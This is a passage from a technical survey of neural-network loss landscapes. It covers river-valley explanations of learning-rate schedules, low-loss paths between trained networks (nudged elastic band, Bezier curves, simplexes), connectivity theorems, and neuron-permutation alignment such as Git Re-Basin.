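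The top part still has a function. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removes it from the first step onward. Accuracy often matched or exceeded that of SGD, but the loss frequently diverged at larger learning rates, plausibly because updates in the steep directions keep the run from moving uphill along them, even though they contribute little to long-term progress.

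Gur-Ari and colleagues were right about the gradient. The inference about learning is what failed.

### A valley with a descending floor

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, propose a similar picture for language models. They conjecture that the loss is shaped like a river valley. The river is a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest eigenvector of the Hessian. The loss must curve upward much more steeply in every other direction, and the river must change direction slowly. The loss during a run is then the sum of the loss at the nearest point on the river and the extra loss from bouncing between the hillsides.

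They developed the picture to explain a puzzling training schedule, which keeps the learning rate high for most of a run and then cuts it quickly. During the long first phase, the loss falls slowly and stays higher than under other schedules. It then drops sharply during the cut, and the model often ends up better.

A two-parameter example shows how this can happen. Let the loss be 50x² − y, so that the river is the line x = 0 and the floor falls by 1 for every unit of y. Start at (0, 0) and add noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the gradient in the x direction. The expected results are:

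| Learning rate | Steps | Distance along the river | Loss from bouncing | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.63 | 1.63 |
| 0.001, then 0.0001 | 1,000 + 300 | 1.03 | 0.26 | −0.77 |

After 1,000 steps, the run with the higher learning rate looks much worse, although it has traveled ten times as far. Lowering the learning rate lets it settle toward the floor and reveals the progress it had made.

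A slice across this valley shows the same parabola, 50x², everywhere along the river, so it can't show whether the run has moved downstream. A plane that includes both directions is only slightly better. At the higher learning rate, the run typically sits about 0.23 from the river. Over that distance, the loss rises by 2.6 up the wall but falls by only 0.23 along the river, so the plot looks like a trough with a nearly level bottom.

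How often a researcher saves checkpoints also affects the plot. In one step, noise moves the run about 0.1 across the valley, while the slope moves it 0.001 along the river. Over 10,000 steps, the run travels 10 units along the river but stays about 0.23 from it on average. The first principal component of widely spaced checkpoints would therefore point along the river, whereas the top Hessian eigenvector points up the valley wall. Both plots are accurate, but the one along the eigenvector leaves out nearly all the progress.

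Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it at a constant learning rate and plotted the loss on the line between the checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The loss dipped between the checkpoints, as it would if they sat on opposite sides of a valley. In a second run, they cut the learning rate over the same stretch, and the loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second.

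Both curves fit the theory, but noisy training in an ordinary bowl could also produce them. If two checkpoints lie at independent random positions around the bottom of a quadratic bowl, the point halfway between them has on average half their excess loss, so the loss also dips along the line between them. The curves are therefore good evidence for steep walls and bouncing, but weaker evidence for a river. Comparing early and late checkpoints after training each further at a lower learning rate would test more directly whether the valley floor descends.

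The theory's results for SGD also assume a straight river with no noise along it. They are only conjectured to extend to a curved river or to one with several flat dimensions.

Wen and colleagues attribute the steep walls to uncertainty in language. In their toy model, which predicts a resident's name from a city, the trace of the Hessian of each city's loss at the optimum is 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each name. If 99% of residents share one name and the rest share another, the trace is about 0.02. With ten equally common names it is 0.9, about 45 times as large. Ambiguous continuations therefore create the steep walls, while predictable facts lie along the flat floor.

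### Slices taken during language-model training

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and found that the loss abruptly starts to fall more slowly early in training. The slowdown came around step 5,900 for the smallest model, at a loss of 4.05, and around step 4,600 for the largest, at a loss of 3.16.

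To find out why, they plotted the loss along the direction of the next update, with a separate curve for each token that the model had to predict. Near the update, the curves were almost straight. Some sloped down and others up, so an update that improved some predictions worsened others. They measured the cancellation as

1 − |Σ changes| / Σ |changes|.

If one token's loss falls by 1 and another's rises by 0.9, this measure is 0.95 and the average loss hardly moves. During deceleration, the measure rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself cuts the improvement in average loss tenfold. The average size of the individual changes fell only from 0.75 to 0.5. An ordinary slice averages over all tokens, so it can look nearly flat along the update even when the loss curves for individual tokens are steep.

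The curvature along the update direction had already peaked and was falling when deceleration began. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the landscape gets sharper and the updates start to overshoot. The measurement covers only one direction at each step, so it provides little information about curvature elsewhere.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured the largest Hessian eigenvalues instead, mainly in LLaMA-2-style models with 93 million and 170 million parameters. The eigenvalues were very low at initialization, jumped after the first update, and then fell steeply. Slices along a fixed random direction widened over the same period. (Sharpness rose in the MultiBERT model, so the early fall need not continue for a whole run or occur in every model.)

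The early sharpness helps explain why training programs usually start with warmup, a gradual increase in the learning rate. On a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent becomes unstable once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. When Zhou and colleagues shortened warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked or stalled around the end of warmup, and higher learning rates produced higher spikes. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate over most of the range they tested, but not at the highest rate.

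Their optimizer, AdamW, rescales each parameter's step, so its stability limit depends on a rescaled Hessian. They plot the falling eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian. Those of the rescaled Hessian may well fall too, but the experiment with short warmups is the stronger evidence.

Later in training, the slices were wider for models trained with batches of 0.49 million tokens than for those trained with 7.8 million. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to SGD noise, which tends to push runs toward flatter regions. But they did not normalize their random directions, so the difference could come from weight size alone, as it did with VGG-9. Using the same random direction for every checkpoint doesn't correct for that. Comparing the batch sizes requires either filter-normalized slices or a check that the weights are similar in size.

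## Finding curved low-loss paths between solutions

The straight line between two networks trained from different random initializations usually crosses a region of high loss. Two groups independently found that curved paths of low loss connect such pairs, so high loss on the straight line does not mean that the solutions lie in separate valleys. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method from chemistry that finds the easiest route between two arrangements of a molecule. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, chose a simple type of curve and trained its shape with SGD.

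### The nudged elastic band

Draxler and colleagues look for the path from A to B whose highest loss is as low as possible. A computer could find this path exactly by searching a fine grid if the network had only two parameters, but with a million parameters it has to start from some path and improve it.

One way is to place a chain of networks p₁, p₂, … on the straight segment, join neighbours with springs of stiffness k, and use gradient descent to minimize

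E = Σ L(pᵢ) + Σ ½k‖pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ‖².

The networks in the chain are called pivots. If the springs are weak, the pivots slide toward lower loss, leaving few on the highest-loss stretch of the path, which matters most. If the springs are stiff, they pull the curves in the path straighter, so it passes through higher loss than necessary.

The nudged elastic band (NEB) avoids both problems by using only part of each force. If τ is the direction of the path at a pivot, the loss pushes the pivot only sideways, with force

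F = −(∇L − (∇L · τ) τ),

and the springs act only along the path, where they keep the pivots evenly spaced. Once the sideways force is zero everywhere, the band lies on a minimum energy path. Draxler and colleagues found no spring stiffness that worked well everywhere, so they dropped the springs and simply respaced the pivots at every step.

AutoNEB, the version they used, also decides how many pivots the path needs:

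1. Place a few pivots evenly along the segment from A to B.
2. Run NEB for 1,000 or 2,000 steps, estimating the gradient at each pivot from a random batch.
3. Measure the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbouring pivots.
4. Insert a new pivot where the loss is too far above the linear interpolation between its neighbours. The threshold is 20% of the range of losses along the path.
5. Repeat for 14 rounds, lowering the learning rate in later rounds.

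One such search costs about as much as training the network once.

NEB stops at any path that small sideways shifts can't improve, even if a very different path has lower loss. In the ring-shaped valley, the gradient on the straight segment has no sideways part, so without noise a band that starts there would never leave. The highest loss on a path from NEB is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest maximum loss that any path between the two solutions could have.

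These bounds can be combined, because joining a path from A to B with one from B to C gives a path from A to C whose highest loss is the larger of the two maxima. Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks per architecture, connected one of them to the other nine, and then repeatedly searched for a lower-loss route around the worst connection.

### Training a single bend

Garipov and colleagues mainly use the quadratic Bezier curve

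φ(t) = (1 − t)² A + 2t(1 − t) c + t² B,

which starts at A when t = 0 and ends at B when t = 1. The endpoints stay fixed, and training adjusts only c, which has as many entries as the network has weights. If c starts at the midpoint of A and B, the curve is initially the straight segment. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the weights φ(t), and the loss of that network on a batch.
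3. Compute the gradient g of this loss with respect to φ(t), as in ordinary training.
4. Subtract 2t(1 − t)g, multiplied by the learning rate, from c.

The factor 2t(1 − t) is how far φ(t) moves for each unit that c moves. Training the curve usually takes less than 50% longer per epoch than ordinary training.

Their other type of path is a chain of two straight segments, from A to c and from c to B, so c itself must have low loss. The Bezier curve bends toward c without passing through it, and its halfway point is ¼A + ½c + ¼B. In the ring-shaped valley, for example, a Bezier curve with c = (0, 2) lowers the peak loss from 1 to about 0.06, although the loss at c is 9.

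### Average loss, highest loss and batch normalization

Training at random values of t minimizes the average loss along the curve, but a barrier depends on the highest loss. A path with zero loss except for a triangular spike of height 2 over 1% of its length has an average loss of only 0.01.

The average loss along a path limits the maximum only if the loss can't change too quickly. Suppose the loss is zero at both ends and changes by at most K per unit of t. The area under a spike of height M is then at least M²/K, so if the average loss is m, the peak is at most √(Km). For neural networks, nobody has a useful value of K. Draxler and colleagues say they can't bound how steep the loss gets, so they sample their paths densely. Garipov and colleagues check 121 evenly spaced points.

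In their measurements, the maximum along a path was sometimes far above the average. On the straight segment between two Wide ResNets, training error averaged 5.4% but peaked at 65.6%. For a ResNet-158, the trained chain and the trained Bezier curve had nearly the same average loss (0.017 and 0.018), but the maximum was 0.047 on the chain and 0.022 on the curve.

Batch normalization can also create a barrier unrelated to the weights, because the running averages stored for A and B do not describe the networks between them. Suppose a filter's output has variance 1 in both A and B, and the two outputs are uncorrelated. Halfway along the straight segment, the filter's output is the average of the two, with variance ½. Interpolating the stored values would still give a variance of 1, so the normalized output would be about 30% too small. Over ten such layers, the signal could shrink to about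 3% of its proper size.

Garipov and colleagues therefore recompute the batch-normalization statistics at every point they evaluate. Their VGG-16 networks had no batch normalization, so stale statistics can't have caused the barriers between them.

### The 2018 results

For each pair of networks, Garipov and colleagues report the highest training loss and the highest test error on the straight segment and on the trained curve:

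| Network and data | Loss, endpoints | Loss, segment | Loss, Bezier | Test error, endpoints | Test error, segment | Test error, Bezier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
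| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, so random guessing gives an error of 99%. The losses include the weight-decay penalty. For a recurrent network that predicts text, the highest test perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 79 at the endpoints, 616 on the straight segment between them and 84 on the Bezier curve.

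The two-segment chains did about as well, except for the one between the Wide ResNets. Its reported test error peaked at 10.4%, more than twice that of the endpoints, although its training error was zero throughout. The 10.4% figure may be a mistake.

For the CIFAR-10 networks, the Bezier curves were 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as the straight segment between the endpoints, and the chains were 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. Different curves can connect the same two networks. When Garipov and colleagues trained two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, the two bends ended up 29.6 apart, compared with 50 between the endpoints.

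Draxler and colleagues plotted the loss along the straight segment but did not tabulate it. For their AutoNEB paths, they report averages of the highest values:

| Network and data | Training loss, endpoints | Training loss, highest on path | Test error, endpoints | Test error, highest on path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer CNN, 12 channels, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
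| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 0.353 | 0.544 | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 23.7% | 24.6% |

The title's "essentially no barriers" is accurate relative to the loss of an untrained network, which is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, but less so relative to the loss of a trained one. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the peak loss is seven times the loss at the endpoints, and ordinary training was already below that peak by epoch 71 of 136. The averages also cover only the nine best connections among the ten networks. If a path between two networks uses several of these connections, its peak is the highest of theirs, so the average over all 45 pairs would be at least as high.

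Draxler and colleagues conclude that barriers shrink as networks get wider and deeper. The width trend is clear for the one-layer networks on CIFAR-10, where going from 12 to 96 channels reduced the rise in loss from 0.095 to 0.058. The depth trend is less regular, with rises of 0.19, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.26 for ResNets with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-100. Since these rises are upper bounds on the barriers, the search may have worked less well in the deeper networks.

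### Different predictions along the path

A path of constant accuracy can be trivial to construct. In a ReLU network with n layers and no batch normalization, multiplying the weights of each layer i by s and its biases by sⁱ multiplies all the output scores by sⁿ. The predicted labels therefore don't change as s shrinks from 1 until it reaches exactly 0. Any two such networks A and B can be joined by shrinking A to the origin and then growing B from it, and the accuracy never drops below that of the worse network except at the origin. Garipov and colleagues use this path as a baseline for their trained curves, which keep the loss low, whereas the loss on the trivial path rises to the level of guessing.

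The trained curves also pass through networks that make different predictions. For a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, averaging the predictions of A with those of the network at t = 0.4 gave as low a test error as averaging those of A and B. Rescaling A's weights couldn't produce such a network, because it leaves every prediction unchanged.

The networks along a curve differ only to a limited extent, however. Averaging the predictions of 50 networks along a chain gave an error of 21.03%, compared with 22.0% for its two endpoints and 21.01% for three independently trained networks. The chain is built from three sets of weights, so the other 47 networks seem to have added little.

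### Networks trained in different ways

The first experiments connected networks trained with identical settings. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, trained a reference VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and six others that each differed from it in one respect:

- a batch size of 4,000 instead of 100
- Adam instead of SGD
- a learning rate that fell linearly instead of in steps
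- a hundredth of the weight decay
- initial weights on three times the scale
- no random alteration of the training images

They trained a one-bend chain from the reference network to each of the others. Within a few epochs, the networks along every chain did almost as well on validation data as its endpoints. Any two of the seven networks are therefore connected through the reference network. This is good evidence that low-loss paths don't depend on matching training settings, but it covers one architecture and one data set.

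Gotmare and colleagues then used the method to test a popular explanation of why it helps to raise the learning rate again several times during training. According to this explanation, each restart pushes the network out of one local minimum and into another. Trained low-loss chains connected the checkpoints at epochs 30 and 70 to the one at epoch 150, so the checkpoints didn't appear to be in separate basins, even though the straight lines between the same pairs crossed higher loss. Along the chain between epochs 70 and 150, the training loss was lower than at the checkpoints but the validation loss was higher, so a path trained on the training loss can overfit as a network can.

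### Networks that solve physics problems

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard looked for Bezier curves between networks trained to solve differential equations. They minimized

½ ∫ (L(φ(t)) − L(A))² dt,

the average squared departure from the loss at A. Squaring makes a tall, narrow spike count for more than a long, low rise with the same area, so this objective is closer to measuring the barrier. For a one-dimensional equation, the straight line crossed a high barrier and the trained curve was flat, with both the energy loss and the squared-error loss.

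They also found that each solution was part of a large flat region. From a trained network, they took 500 steps of length 1, each along the Hessian eigenvector whose eigenvalue was closest to zero. They ended about 20 away from the starting point, or 2.5 times the length of the trained weight vector, and the loss changed by less than 0.000000001. Part of the reason is that the last layer computes a weighted sum of 20 functions from the earlier layers, and only 11 of these were independent with the energy loss (13 with the squared error). Some combinations of output weights can therefore change without limit while the output stays the same.

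Their second problem, a twisted elastic disc, was harder. Networks on the straight line often represented a disc turned inside out, for which the loss is undefined, so Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard had to replace the invalid values with a small constant. They found a flat curve only when the second initialization was the first plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. With larger differences between the initializations, the search for c did not converge. They leave open whether no path exists or the optimizer failed to find one.

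Failing to find a low-loss path between two solutions is only weak evidence that a barrier separates them. In 2016, Freeman and Bruna's *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* presented a method that built low-loss chains between MNIST networks. According to Garipov and colleagues, it was difficult to maintain even 80% accuracy with that method on CIFAR-10. In 2018, other methods found nearly flat paths between much more accurate CIFAR-10 networks.

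### From curves to volumes

Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, replaced the curve with a simplex, the shape that generalizes a triangle and a tetrahedron to more dimensions. Its corners are trained solutions and additional connecting points, and every network inside it is a weighted average of the corners. To connect A and B, they use two simplexes that share all their connecting points. They train these points one at a time by minimizing

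(average loss of 5 random networks inside) − λ log(volume).

Without the volume term, a new connecting point could sit on top of an old one and add nothing.

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, they added ten connecting points before the volume collapsed and concluded that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. They also joined seven solutions in one structure with nine connecting points. If this is right, a low-loss curve like those found in 2018 is one of infinitely many inside a larger region.

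The evidence that the interior has low loss is fairly weak. Benton and colleagues tested 25 random networks from each structure, and all had a training accuracy above 98%. If a tenth of the volume had high loss, 25 uniform draws would miss it about 7% of the time. Random draws also rarely land near the original solutions. In a simplex with 11 corners, a uniformly random point gives a particular corner more than half of the weight only about once in 1,000 draws, so the test covers the middle of the region much better than the areas near A or B.

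### Why the published planes show a valley

The best-known figure from Garipov and colleagues has three panels. The first shows a plane through three independently trained ResNet-164 networks, each in its own well. The other two show different planes through two of these networks, A and B, in which a curved valley joins them.

The difference comes entirely from the third point that defines the plane, which is another trained network in the first panel and c in the others. In those other panels, the horizontal axis runs along B − A, and the vertical axis runs along the part of c − A perpendicular to it. Every point on the trained curve is a weighted sum of A, B and c with weights that add up to 1, so the curve lies in the plane. Training adjusted every entry of c to lower the loss along that curve, so the plot was bound to show a valley if training succeeded.

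All three panels are correct slices of the same landscape. The second and third prove that a low-loss route exists, but they don't show how common such planes are. Draxler and colleagues plotted a plane through A, B and the average of the path's pivots. A path with many pivots generally doesn't lie in a single plane, so the contours drawn under it may not match its actual loss. The same is true of contours under projected checkpoints.

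### A 136-parameter network with a sudden drop

The solutions in these experiments all came from training, but a landscape can also contain good solutions that training never reaches. Gamst and Walker (2017), in *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, built one by hand. Their network has 136 parameters, with one input, one output and five hidden layers of five neurons. They chose weights that produce a fine sawtooth on top of a slow curve, then trained 320,000 networks of the same size to reproduce that output. None of the runs found a perfect solution, although the hand-chosen weights were one. Nearly all learned the slow curve and smoothed out the sawtooth, which left a typical squared error of about 0.0045.

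They used NEB to find paths from 100 of the trained networks to the perfect, hand-built solution. Along these paths, the loss stayed flat and slightly bumpy for most of the way, then dropped sharply near the hand-built solution. Gradient descent would have little to guide it on the flat stretch. The trained networks were typically a distance of 6 to 8 from each other, but all were about 10 from the hand-built one and lay to one side of it.

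The plotted paths may also understate the loss along the route. When Gamst and Walker evaluated networks between neighbouring pivots, the loss was much higher than at the pivots, because the valleys curved too sharply for straight links to stay inside them. They left those points out, so their plots don't show that a continuous path exists at the plotted loss. AutoNEB checks for these rises in loss between pivots and adds more pivots where it finds them.

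Their result shows that some pairs of minima have no flat route between them. This is compatible with the 2018 results, which concern solutions that SGD finds in much larger networks. Network size seems to matter here, since a network with ten layers of ten neurons learned more of the sawtooth. Draxler and colleagues cite earlier work in which high barriers separated the minima of a network with three hidden neurons and disappeared when the network had more.

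### Connected sublevel sets

Theorems about mode connectivity usually concern sublevel sets. The sublevel set at a loss value c contains all parameter settings with a loss of at most c. If two solutions lie in the same connected piece of this set, a path joins them along which the loss never exceeds c.

Freeman and Bruna proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer are "asymptotically connected", meaning that two solutions can be joined by a path whose loss exceeds theirs by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the layer gets wider. This bound also depends on the data. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks such as VGGs and ResNets, and it doesn't readily extend to them.

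A landscape with connected sublevel sets can still have poor local minima, so Freeman and Bruna's inference that it has none is slightly too strong. For example, if a loss of one parameter equals 1 for all negative values and then falls to 0, all its sublevel sets are connected, yet gradient descent can't move from anywhere on the flat part. In *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) distinguish poor local minima from spurious valleys, which they define as connected pieces of a sublevel set that contain no global minimum. Without spurious valleys, a path that never rises leads from any poor local minimum to lower loss, but such minima can still exist. For sigmoid networks with at least three different one-dimensional inputs, they cite a proof that some choice of labels produces a suboptimal local minimum.

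Other theorems cover deep networks, but only very wide ones. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* describes one set of results that requires the first hidden layer to have more neurons than there are training examples, or more than 50,000 neurons for CIFAR-10.

### Dropout stability

In *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) start from dropout stability, a property of some trained networks. A network is dropout stable if removing a large share of its neurons and rescaling the rest raises the loss by no more than a small amount ε. The spare neurons then make it possible to construct a low-loss path between solutions explicitly.

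The construction is easiest to follow for a network with one hidden layer and a loss that is convex in the network's outputs, such as squared error or cross-entropy. Suppose A still works with only the first half of its hidden neurons, and B with only the second half.

1. Starting from A, gradually change the outgoing weights until only the first half is active. The outputs are linear in these weights, so the loss is convex along this segment and never exceeds the higher of its two ends.
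2. The second half now has no effect on the output. Change its incoming weights to those of B's second half. The loss stays the same.
3. Gradually move the outgoing weights from A's active half to B's. By convexity, the loss again stays below the higher end.
4. The first half now has no effect, so change its incoming weights to those of B's first half.
5. Gradually restore B's full outgoing weights.

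Along the path between A and B, the loss never exceeds the larger of L(A) and L(B) by more than ε. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) proves a version of this result for deeper networks, which requires that half of the neurons in the layers concerned be removable. The paper also argues that wider networks trained with SGD come closer to meeting this condition. Kuditipudi and colleagues also derive connectivity from noise stability, a related tolerance to random disturbances. In wide layers, the effects of randomly dropping many inputs mostly cancel.

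This explains why width helps, and it allows A and B to compute different functions. But the guarantee is weak when ε is large, and training doesn't ensure that half of a network's neurons can be removed with little increase in loss. The constructed path also passes through networks with half of their neurons switched off, so the theorem doesn't explain why a smooth curve with one control point is enough, or why SGD finds that curve within a few epochs.

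### Continuous symmetries

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* starts from changes to the weights that leave the loss the same. In a network that multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂, for any invertible matrix g, replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ doesn't change the loss. If all the matrices are square and the data has full rank, such replacements can turn any perfect solution into any other, so the set of perfect solutions has the same shape as the set of invertible matrices.

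That set has two separate pieces, matrices with positive determinant and matrices with negative determinant, because a continuous path between them would have to pass through determinant zero. With l layers, l − 1 matrices are free, so the solutions form 2ˡ⁻¹ pieces. This number doesn't depend on the width, as long as every layer is equally wide. With two layers, making the hidden layer wider than the input and output connects the two pieces. Reordering neurons can also move a solution from one piece to another.

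Skip connections can also join separate pieces of the solution set. For example, with three single-number weights, the solutions to w₃w₂w₁ = 1 form four pieces. A skip connection around the first two weights changes the condition to w₃(w₂w₁ + 1) = 1. This adds a line of solutions with w₁ = 0, w₃ = 1 and any value of w₂, connecting the two pieces with positive w₃ and leaving three pieces in total.

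When a symmetry g turns one solution into another and has a suitable logarithm, the paper gives a connecting path that requires no training: apply exp(t log g) to the first solution as t goes from 0 to 1. For a rescaling by α, this multiplies one layer by αᵗ and divides the next by αᵗ, which keeps the loss exactly constant. If such a path bends only gently, the straight line between the solutions stays close to it. For endpoints a distance d apart and a path with curvature at most κ, the gap is at most about κd²/8 when κd is small. The formula behind this estimate gives no bound once d exceeds 2/κ.

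For nonlinear networks the theory is much less complete, because nobody has a full list of their symmetries. The paper uses an approximate symmetry for networks with one hidden layer and proves that moving along it changes the outputs by no more than the size of the original outputs. This is a weak guarantee, since a network that always outputs zero would also satisfy it. In the experiments, the loss along these approximate paths stayed well below the loss on the straight line. A larger gap is that exact symmetries alone can't explain the curves of Garipov and colleagues, because those curves connect networks that make different predictions and exact symmetries leave every output unchanged.

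## Barriers that depend on neuron order and on shared training

Two independently trained networks usually have a loss barrier on the straight segment between them, even when a curved low-loss path connects them. This is partly because the neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Two networks can contain similar neurons in different positions, but a straight line averages the weights position by position.

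### Two neurons in the wrong order

Take a network with two hidden neurons,

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

Its incoming weights are (1, −1), and so are its outgoing weights. Swapping the neurons turns both lists into (−1, 1) but only reverses the order of two terms in a sum, so the function is still x. A fraction t of the way from the first copy to the second, both lists are (1 − 2t, −(1 − 2t)), and the network computes

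(1 − 2t)² x.

Halfway between the two copies, every weight is zero, so the output is zero too. The loss 0.5(f − x)², averaged over the examples x = 1 and x = −1, rises from 0 at the first copy to 0.5 at the midpoint and falls back to 0 at the second. This barrier comes entirely from how the neurons are numbered, because the two copies would be the same point if their neurons were numbered the same way.

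With only two hidden neurons, a curved path can't avoid a rise in loss either. The first neuron's incoming weight has to change sign, and when it is zero, the other neuron responds to positive inputs or negative ones but not both. A spare neuron solves this, as it did for the loss |1 − uv|. If the spare has an incoming weight of 1, the first neuron's outgoing weight can gradually be moved over to it, and the first neuron's incoming weight can then change sign without affecting the output. Two more moves of this kind complete the swap at zero loss. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, cite a more general proof by Şimşek and colleagues. It shows that if a network is just wide enough to fit its data and its perfect solutions are isolated reorderings of one another, one extra neuron per layer connects them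 all.

Reordering a layer's neurons in a deeper network means applying the same permutation to the rows of its weight matrix, its biases, and the columns of the next layer's matrix. A layer of d neurons has d! possible orders. Three hidden layers of 512 neurons each have about 10³⁵⁰⁰ combinations, and Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for a ResNet-50. All orders are equally likely under random initialization, so independent runs have practically no chance of ending with matching orders.

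### One region after reordering

Entezari and colleagues conjecture that the neurons in most solutions found by SGD can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight segment between any two of those solutions. The formal version applies only to networks above some unspecified width. If the conjecture is true, typical solutions all lie in one region once their neurons are in the right order, but the landscape would still contain a copy of that region for every order.

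Before any reordering of neurons, Entezari and colleagues measured barriers of 1.7 percentage points of training error on MNIST and 49 on CIFAR-10 for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. For VGG-16, the barrier was about 90 points on both datasets, which is as bad as guessing. In shallow networks, adding width raised the barrier until the network was roughly wide enough to fit the training data, then lowered it. Adding layers raised the barrier steeply.

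They prove a version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. For a given input, some reordering brings the output of the interpolated network close to the interpolation of the two outputs, and the gap shrinks with the number of hidden neurons h roughly as

h^(−1/(2d + 4)),

where d is the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving this bound takes about 2¹⁵⁷² times as many neurons. The theorem shows that the mechanism is possible, but says nothing useful about networks of realistic size.

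Another partial result covers linear networks with square weight matrices, whose perfect solutions form several separate pieces. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves that if each layer has at least two neurons, any two of these solutions can be brought into the same piece by reordering neurons. But the path between them within that piece may be curved, so this result is weaker than Entezari and colleagues' conjecture.

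Testing the conjecture directly requires finding the right neuron order. One layer of 16 neurons has about 20 trillion possible orders, which is near the limit of exhaustive search. Entezari and colleagues used simulated annealing, which searches by making random changes. It removed the barrier for some shallow MNIST networks but not for VGGs or ResNets.

An indirect test compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between copies of one trained network, each with its neurons shuffled at random. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers were very similar, both before and after the search. For shallow networks, this is decent evidence that independent training creates no larger barriers than shuffling does. For VGGs and ResNets it is almost no evidence, because both kinds of barrier are at the level of random guessing, as they would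 be for almost any two unrelated networks.

The shuffled copies are more useful for checking the search. Some ordering of their neurons certainly removes the barrier, but the search failed to find one in the deep networks. A failed search is therefore not evidence against the conjecture.

### Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth and colleagues made the search fast enough for deep networks. Their most practical method, weight matching, keeps network A fixed and reorders B to bring its weights as close to A's as possible:

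1. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
2. Find the order of B's neurons in that layer that maximizes the sum of products between A's weights and B's, counting the weights into the layer and out of it.
3. Repeat over all the layers, in random order, until nothing changes.

In the two-neuron example, the original order of the second copy scores −4 and the swapped order scores 4. Step 2 is a standard assignment problem with a fast exact solution. Finding the best order for all layers jointly is NP-hard, so the procedure can stop at a suboptimal order. The procedure takes seconds to a few minutes.

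A second method, activation matching, pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training data. A third adjusts the neuron order to reduce the loss at the midpoint of the segment. It gave slightly better results than the other methods but required far more compute.

All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between ResNet-20s with weight matching, but only when they made the networks much wider than usual. At normal width, barriers remained for ResNet-20 and VGG-16. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%. Weight matching also found no barrier-free segments between networks early in training.

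Even with so many orders available, some pairs of good networks have a barrier between them under every order. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed such a pair by hand. SGD would not normally find these solutions, so the pair doesn't refute the conjecture. Weight matching chooses an order without using the loss, so it can't have been fitted to flatten the segment. The zero barriers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are therefore evidence that independent runs end in reordered copies of the same region.

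Negative results are much harder to interpret. The barriers at normal width could mean that the search missed a good neuron order, that the networks differ by some other symmetry, or that they learned different things. Ainsworth and colleagues concede that the conjecture is "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width.

### Shrunken activations at the midpoint

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that much of the barrier left after alignment has a simpler cause. Matched neurons are similar but not identical. In the first layer, a neuron's input sum at the midpoint is the average of the sums X₁ and X₂ in the two networks. If both have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, then

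Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (0.5 + 0.5ρ) Var(X₁).

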